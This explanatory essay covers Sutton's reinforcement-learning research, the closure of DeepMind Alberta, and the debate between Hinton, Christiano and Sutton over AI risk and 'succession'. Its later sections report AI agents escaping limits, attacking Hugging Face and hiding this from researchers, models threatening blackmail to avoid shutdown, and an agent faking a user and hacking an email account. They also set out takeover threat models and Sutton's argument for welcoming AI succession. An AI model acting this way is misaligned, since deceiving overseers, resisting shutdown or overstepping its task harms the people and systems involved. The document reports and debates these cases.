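Long before 2021, Sutton had proposed the reward hypothesis, a related claim that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Precup, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed this way if the reward depends only on the agent's latest experience. For example, a robot might have to turn left in either one of two rooms and right in the other. Turning left in the first room is good only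 if the robot turns right in the second, so a reward given for each turn separately cannot describe the task.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out exactly which goals can be expressed as reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. Given some assumptions about what the hypothesis means, it holds for a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

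- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t before A and before B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

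The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a number u can measure how good each history is. One could then define the reward for each step as the resulting change in u. But u may depend on everything that has happened so far, which an agent with limited memory could not keep track of. The fifth condition removes that dependence and gives

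u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t placed before it, and r(t) is the reward for that step. This is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards in reinforcement learning, except that the discount γ can vary from step to step.

Goals with a hard limit can break the independence condition. For example, a taxi company might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 4 and has a safety score of 1. Plan B earns 10 but has a safety score of −1, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and has a safety score of 1. If a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and C, choosing A gives average earnings of 2 and average safety of 1, while choosing B gives 5 and 0. The gamble with B is now within the limit and earns more, so the company prefers it.

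Aversion to risk can violate the fifth condition. An agent that prefers a steady total may need to choose a low reward after a high one and a high reward after a low one, and it can't do that if it ignores earlier rewards. The remedy is to include the earlier reward in the information that determines the next one.

So Sutton's hypothesis holds for only some goals. Bowling and colleagues regard the conditions as a description of rational goals, and they reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing what people want from how they behave. That reply doesn't help much with the taxi company, whose safety limit seems reasonable. A more precise version of Vamplew's objection still holds, which is that anyone who wants strict priorities or hard limits has to give up at least one of the five conditions.

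### The Alberta Plan

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out a 5-to-10-year programme for understanding how an agent learns to get reward, whatever the reward is. They wanted an agent that starts out simple, lives for a long time in a world far more complex than itself, and learns to predict and control what it experiences.

Most AI systems learn during a training phase and then stop. The plan's agent would learn and plan at every moment, without examples prepared by people. Sutton's reason is that the world is too large for any agent to learn in advance and keeps changing, so the agent's knowledge is always an approximation that needs updating. He and his former student Khurram Javed later called this the big world hypothesis. The agent's computing power is also limited, and *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) addresses this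 limit with agents that control how often they make decisions.

The 12 steps start with the simplest form of each problem and gradually assemble a complete agent:

| Steps | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn continually from examples, first with fixed inputs and then by creating useful new features from them |
| 3–4 | Do the same when predicting a stream of experience and choosing actions |
| 5–6 | Extend this to tasks that never end, where the goal is a high average reward |
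| 7–9 | Learn a model of the world and use it to plan, including choosing what to plan about |
| 10 | Invent subtasks, learn an option for each one, and plan with those options |
| 11 | Keep testing all of these parts and replace the least useful ones, in a design called Oak |
| 12 | Use such an agent to increase the intelligence of a person or another agent |

Step 1 is modest enough to write in one line. The learner predicts a number y from several inputs, each with its own weight. When it sees the correct answer y*, it adjusts each weight:

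wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an input, rescaled to a standard range, and αᵢ is the step size, which sets how far that input's weight moves. Engineers usually choose one step size for the whole system by hand. Sutton and colleagues want the learner to find a separate one for each input and keep revising it. For example, a system that predicts electricity demand should learn to take large steps for the temperature and tiny ones for yesterday's lottery numbers, and adjust them if the relevance of either input changes.

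Step 12 is closest to Pilarski's work. An early version would supplement a person's abilities with a predictive system, much as a prosthetic arm might predict its user's next movement. Sutton and colleagues say the later steps are vague and likely to change.

The plan is ambitious, and progress has been slow. In 2022 Sutton put the chance of AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022). Three years later he was still working on step 1. However, the steps were not meant to be finished strictly in order, and other researchers have worked on later ones.

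### Networks that lose the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, found that leaving training switched on is not enough for continual learning, because standard networks gradually become worse at learning anything new. This problem is distinct from the better-known one of forgetting old material.

They used ImageNet, the photograph collection that had made AlexNet famous. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The network then trained on another pair, keeping its learned weights except those in the output layer. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

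On the early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and is far less powerful. The researchers saw the same pattern with many network designs and settings.

A second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

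The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk with a standard algorithm improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, even though its environment had not changed.

Inside the failing networks, many units had gone silent or become too similar to one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains as usual but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score for each unit:

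score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb what the network has already learned. It then protects the unit from replacement until the unit has had time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 test, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks.

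Dohare and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning "does not work" when learning must continue. Their evidence for the problem is strong, with at least 30 runs for each main result, but the conclusion is a little too sweeping. An old technique that pulls all weights towards zero kept the ImageNet networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks, though the CIFAR-100 network used it and still fell behind. The networks were also small, because repeating the study with large language models would have cost far too much. In a test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less of their ability to learn.

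### Why DeepMind closed the office

DeepMind Alberta had closed by the time this study appeared. In January 2023 Google said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, and a few days later the Edmonton staff learned that their office would close.

Edmonton was the only international site that DeepMind managed itself, and a spokesperson explained the closure by telling Global News that this made the office "far more resource-intensive to operate" (*DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton*, 2023). The other sites were in Google offices, while DeepMind Alberta rented half a floor from Amii, the city's AI institute. The company's treatment of its staff fits this explanation. It offered researchers and engineers jobs at other offices and laid off everyone else (Snyder, *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province's AI sector*, 2023). It would not have offered to move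 the researchers if it simply wanted to be rid of them. But 27 people cost very little by Google's standards, so the expense of running a separate office doesn't explain why their research wasn't worth the extra money.

Outsiders thought ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, might explain the closure. Cam Linke, who runs Amii, stressed that he was speculating but said Google might have needed to focus on large language models at the expense of other work (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023, *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*). The Edmonton office had not been working on such models, and many of its researchers thought the models merely repeated their training data. Tanner had drafted a proposal to improve them with reinforcement learning, but the office closed before the project could start. Leading AI companies now use reinforcement learning to improve their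 language models.

DeepMind continued to work on reinforcement learning, however. It kept Precup's team in Montreal, promised that work there would "continue to operate as normal", and invited the Edmonton researchers to join the team.

Sutton told Hemmadi in 2025 that he had failed to persuade DeepMind's senior leaders to focus on continual learning, and that the company was too busy chasing "the hype and the buzz" to do careful research. In 2021 he had said that DeepMind understood his need for a long time horizon. Both could be true, since DeepMind could leave him free to pursue his ideas without adopting them. The disagreement would explain why the office had few powerful defenders, but his account doesn't show that it caused the closure.

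DeepMind probably chose Edmonton over Montreal or Toronto because of the building. The rush to respond to ChatGPT probably explains why the company was willing to lose a small group whose work might take ten years to produce results.

### After DeepMind

Almost all the former staff stayed in Edmonton. Tanner and Alex Kearney founded Artificial Agency with two colleagues in March 2023. The company makes AI tools that control characters and adapt the action in video games. By September 2025 it had 25 employees and had raised US$16 million. Adam White and Alden Christianson founded RL Core Technologies with Martha White, an Alberta professor, in October 2023. Its software uses reinforcement learning to run water treatment plants with less power and fewer chemicals.

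The two companies together employed more people than DeepMind Alberta ever had, as Hemmadi points out. They have to sell products, though, so they only partly replace a lab that could spend years on basic questions. Some of that research moved back to the university and Amii, which hired former DeepMind staff and created 20 faculty posts for applying AI to areas such as health and energy. Bowling, still a professor at the university, played a key part in creating those posts. Pilarski is a professor of medicine there and works in its BLINC Lab, according to *The Alberta plan for AI research* (Pilarski, 2022), a page on his website.

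In May 2023 Sutton announced plans for what became the Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit that would use donations to carry out the Alberta Plan and publish the results openly. His partners were two former DeepMind colleagues, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). That September he joined Keen Technologies, an AI startup founded by the video game programmer John Carmack. In March 2025 he and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on reinforcement learning.

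Sutton and Javed left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which shares its name with step 11 of the Alberta Plan. Sutton praised Carmack but called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it happens, without storing it. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, according to Cole (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

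To get there, Sutton wants hardware that works more like a brain and keeps data in place instead of moving it to and from a processor. At Google, Hinton looked to the brain for the same kind of savings, but found that his systems got worse as they became more brain-like. Oak Lab will have to avoid that result.

The lab is also a business. Sutton told Jin (2026), in *A Conversation with Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning*, that he was raising money for it and that it would need to patent some of its ideas to pay for research, while Openmind would go on sharing its work freely.

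## Hinton's resignation in 2023 and the dispute over AI risk

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, when *The New York Times* ran Metz's interview with him, *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023). Hinton, then 75, said part of him regretted his life's work. He had long believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. His more immediate worries were fake text and images, lost jobs, and people who would use AI to do harm.

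Hinton said on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said "has acted very responsibly". He was responding the same day to some readers who had concluded that he quit to attack the company. He also told MIT Technology Review that he left because he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of details.

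Google does not seem to have silenced Hinton. According to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, he discussed AI with the network in late March, while he still worked for Google. Asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Resigning freed him from a conflict of interest, and he was close to retirement anyway.

### Copies that learn together

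Two things had changed his mind. The first was how well the new language models worked. Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a real test of understanding. The second was his Forward-Forward work and the accompanying idea of "mortal computation", a form of low-power computing in which the learned weights work only on the particular hardware they were learned on.

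A digital computer spends a lot of energy on making every part behave exactly as specified. In return, the same weights give the same results on any suitable machine, so a company can run thousands of identical copies of a network. Each copy reads different data and works out how every weight should change. The copies then average their changes:

w ← w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

Here w is a weight, gₖ is the gradient that copy k calculated for it (how fast the error rises as the weight rises), and η sets the step size. Every copy applies the same average, so each ends up with what all n copies learned.

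People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. One person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain because the neurons are different. A teacher can only say things, and the student has to adjust their own brain until they would say something similar. Hinton compares this slow process to distillation.

Hinton usually estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. If a network has a trillion weights and each change takes 16 bits to send, one exchange carries 16 trillion bits, or as much as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 25,000 years to say that many.

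That comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Most of those bits are redundant. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2018) cut the traffic between copies by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. Even with a 600-fold reduction, the speaker would still need about 42 years. A sentence can also convey far more than its 100 bits suggest when the listener already knows the subject.

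Averaging also works reliably only while the copies stay nearly identical. Sutton raised a related problem in 2025: an AI that sends out a copy to spend a long time learning something may not be able to take the results back safely, because they could include hidden goals or otherwise corrupt it. So the advantage is clearest in training, when the copies are updated together.

Hinton had another reason to think that digital learning might be better. In 2023 he said that a large language model had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet stored far more facts than any person. He suspected that backpropagation was better than the brain at packing knowledge into connections. But the model was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People learn new skills from far fewer examples, an ability Sutton considers more important.

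### From faster learning to loss of control

An AI that knows more than anyone is not necessarily dangerous. To get from there to a takeover, Hinton needs several further claims:

1. AI will surpass people at planning and persuasion as well as at knowing things.
2. It will pursue goals over long periods.
3. It will adopt subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining power, because these help with almost any goal.
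4. Those subgoals will conflict with what people want.
5. People will be unable to stop it.

The copying argument gives some support to the claim about AI surpassing people. Copying also makes an AI harder to stop, because destroying one machine achieves little if the weights exist elsewhere. The argument provides no evidence about what goals an AI would have.

Hinton relies on examples for this. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. The example partly works against him, since it implies that greater intelligence would prevent the crudest mistakes. He answers that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. He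 thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

The claim about subgoals was almost entirely theoretical in 2023, but it no longer is. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that the agents, whose task was to exploit a software flaw, had worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from human researchers. He also cites models that threatened to blackmail people to avoid being switched off.

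These cases are good evidence that AI agents will deceive people when it helps them finish a task, but weaker evidence that AI will seek power over the long term. Researchers designed the best-known blackmail tests to give the model a motive and compromising information, and the Hugging Face agents were carrying out a hacking task that people had given them. Still, if agents lie to finish small tasks, there is little reason to trust more capable agents with large ones.

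### What Hinton wants done

Hinton's estimate of the risk has changed less than his timelines. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years, slightly up from his earlier 10%. In 2026 he was still giving 10% to 20% for the coming decades. He doesn't claim to have calculated this figure, and in September 2026 he told Australian radio that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%, according to Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.

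The expected arrival date of superintelligence has changed much more. In May 2023 Hinton predicted it would arrive in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". In September 2026 he told the same radio interviewer that most experts expected it within a decade, and a month later he said people had "a couple of years to adapt".

His own research may have contributed to the urgency. Huxiu's *Hinton's Latest Interview* (2026) describes how he discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiments, ran the code and reported results within minutes, work that would once have taken him a week. He still had to choose the problem and interpret the results, but he worries about what will happen when AI can develop its own successor without people.

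On 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke at a private briefing for US senators, which Bernie Sanders had organised to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The other scheduled speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He was slightly more optimistic about politicians after the meeting, but acknowledged that the senators who came were the ones who already took the risks seriously.

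The idea that appealed to Hinton most there was to regulate AI like medicine. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and he wants AI companies to give similar evidence to independent evaluators. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

The analogy has two problems. Drug regulators have established ways to run a trial, but nobody has a test that can show an AI smarter than its testers will remain under control. Approval before release also comes too late if an AI escapes while its developer is training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did.

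An October proposal deals with the second problem more directly. Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists proposed a global organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and keep a record of failures, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The organisation could cover models that a company never sells, but it would depend on governments letting outsiders inspect their most valuable technology.

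In September, one Republican senator blocked another's attempt to fast-track a bill that would have let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN a "kill switch" would not work in the long run. He has often argued that a superintelligence could persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it.

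Hinton has also become more willing to support slowing AI development. In 2023 he did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, because he thought a pause was unrealistic. In September 2026 he called it foolish to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it, and backed a call to slow development by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he said he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China got there first.

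Hinton still says that AI can't be stopped altogether, and that its benefits in medicine and education are too great to refuse. But TechRadar's November 2026 article *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’* quotes him as saying that humanity might have been better off without the technology, and that it may take a serious incident before governments regulate it properly.

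From 9 to 11 November, Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, three evenings of talks in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton admitted there that he and his colleagues had always assumed more intelligent networks would be a good thing. He compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems "call the shots" and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next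 year at about 10%*). Hinton's similar figure is for human extinction over decades, so Christiano is considerably more alarmed about the near future.

Christiano's main example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, it invented another user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. Hinton and Christiano think that training on human ratings encourages such behaviour, because it rewards a model for getting a high score whether or not it has helped.

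In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother caring for a baby is the best example he knows of a more intelligent being influenced by a less intelligent one. Nobody knows how to do that, and he says companies put far too little effort into finding out.

### The objections to Hinton

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

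Hinton made his best-known bad prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, found that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the prediction. Hinton told Lohr that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

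That is a partial defence. AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do much more than read scans, and his advice to stop training them was bad. The mistake gives some reason to distrust his timelines, especially when he predicts AI's effects on the world from what it can do.

It gives less reason to dismiss the risk. Huang's "all" is false, since Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before they succeeded. Hinton's bus analogy is a weak reply because it assumes that the 10% is right, which Huang disputes, and because staying off a bus is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up new medicines. Hinton's admission that everyone is guessing is a better answer, because if nobody can calculate the risk, Huang can't show that it is small. Huang, whose company profits from rapid AI development, said in the same interview that labs that can't control their AI should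 not release it.

After Hinton left Google, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of protests at Google, told *Fast Company* that it was disappointing that he had not stood up for Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they were taking real risks. The two women had co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though it said she had resigned. It fired Mitchell two months later. Jeff Dean, Hinton's own boss, publicly defended the company's handling of Gebru's paper.

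When CNN asked him about this, Hinton said that their concerns were different from his and less "existentially serious" than AI taking over. His answer doesn't address Whittaker's point, which was about solidarity, and it ranks harms that were already happening below one that might never happen. None of this affects whether his argument about superintelligence is correct, but it weakens his statement that Google had acted very responsibly. By his own account, he could not discuss AI's dangers freely until he stopped worrying about the effect on the company. Gebru had lost her job after trying to discuss them from inside Google.

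### Sutton's case for succession

Sutton expects much the same future as Hinton but welcomes it. In "AI Succession", a talk at the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said, "We should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it." He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

In Patel's (2025) interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton argues that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by AI. His argument has four steps. First, no government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time.

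The argument is strongest against hopes for a permanent worldwide ban, but less convincing as proof that succession is inevitable. Countries with no shared view of the good life have still limited nuclear testing and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Delay also matters, because succession in 30 years would leave far more time to influence what the successors are like than succession in three.

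Sutton welcomes it for a separate reason. He regards AI as a major stage in the history of the universe, in which life that merely copies itself gives rise to beings that understand and design minds. He thinks people can choose to see those beings as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He compares preparing for them to the way sensible parents raise children, trying to give them good values without dictating the rest of their lives.

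He also thinks central control is the greater danger, because an authority strong enough to stop anyone in the world from building an advanced AI would have frightening powers, and its leaders might be no wiser than anyone else. In lectures in 2025 he compared calls to control AI's goals with calls to control what people say or whom they trade with, and he sees the same fear of outsiders behind both. In a healthy economy, people with different goals cooperate, and he thinks AIs and people could do the same.

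This is a serious objection to some plans for AI safety, but it applies less to Hinton's own proposals. The containment standards and independent tests he has proposed are closer to aviation rules than to world government. Cooperation between people also depends on nobody being strong enough to ignore everyone else, and a superintelligence might be that strong.

Hinton thinks that large language models understand what they say and may soon lead to superintelligence. Sutton thinks they mostly imitate people and that researchers still need to discover how to build agents that learn from experience. According to Jin's *When Will the 'Era of Experience' Have Its ChatGPT Moment?* (2026), Sutton gave a 10% chance in July 2026 of a deep understanding of intelligence by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. Four years earlier, he had given a 25% chance of humanlike AI by 2030. The two forecasts are of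 slightly different things, but Sutton seems to expect progress to take longer than he once did, while Hinton expects it sooner.

They also disagree about whether humanity can coordinate. Hinton argued in Shanghai in July 2025 that governments could work together to prevent an AI takeover because none of them wants to lose power, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war. Sutton doubts that anyone could organise humanity in that way. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes one of Hinton's attempts to encourage coordination, a discussion with European leaders on 13 November. Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026) reports his warning that humanity could be "toast" if it can't control AI.

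Better evidence could settle those questions, but not whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Sutton cares about the growth of intelligence and doesn't think it has to stay human. Hinton wants people to go on living and talks about finding a way to "share the planet" with superintelligence. Larochelle is vigilant about some aspects of AI, which is a milder position than either.

Even on Sutton's values, a lot depends on how the change happens. He told Patel that he would like it to be voluntary, but nothing in his four steps makes that likely. Children usually succeed their parents without killing them, whereas a takeover of the kind Christiano describes could kill many people who never agreed to it, and being proud of the successors would not help them.
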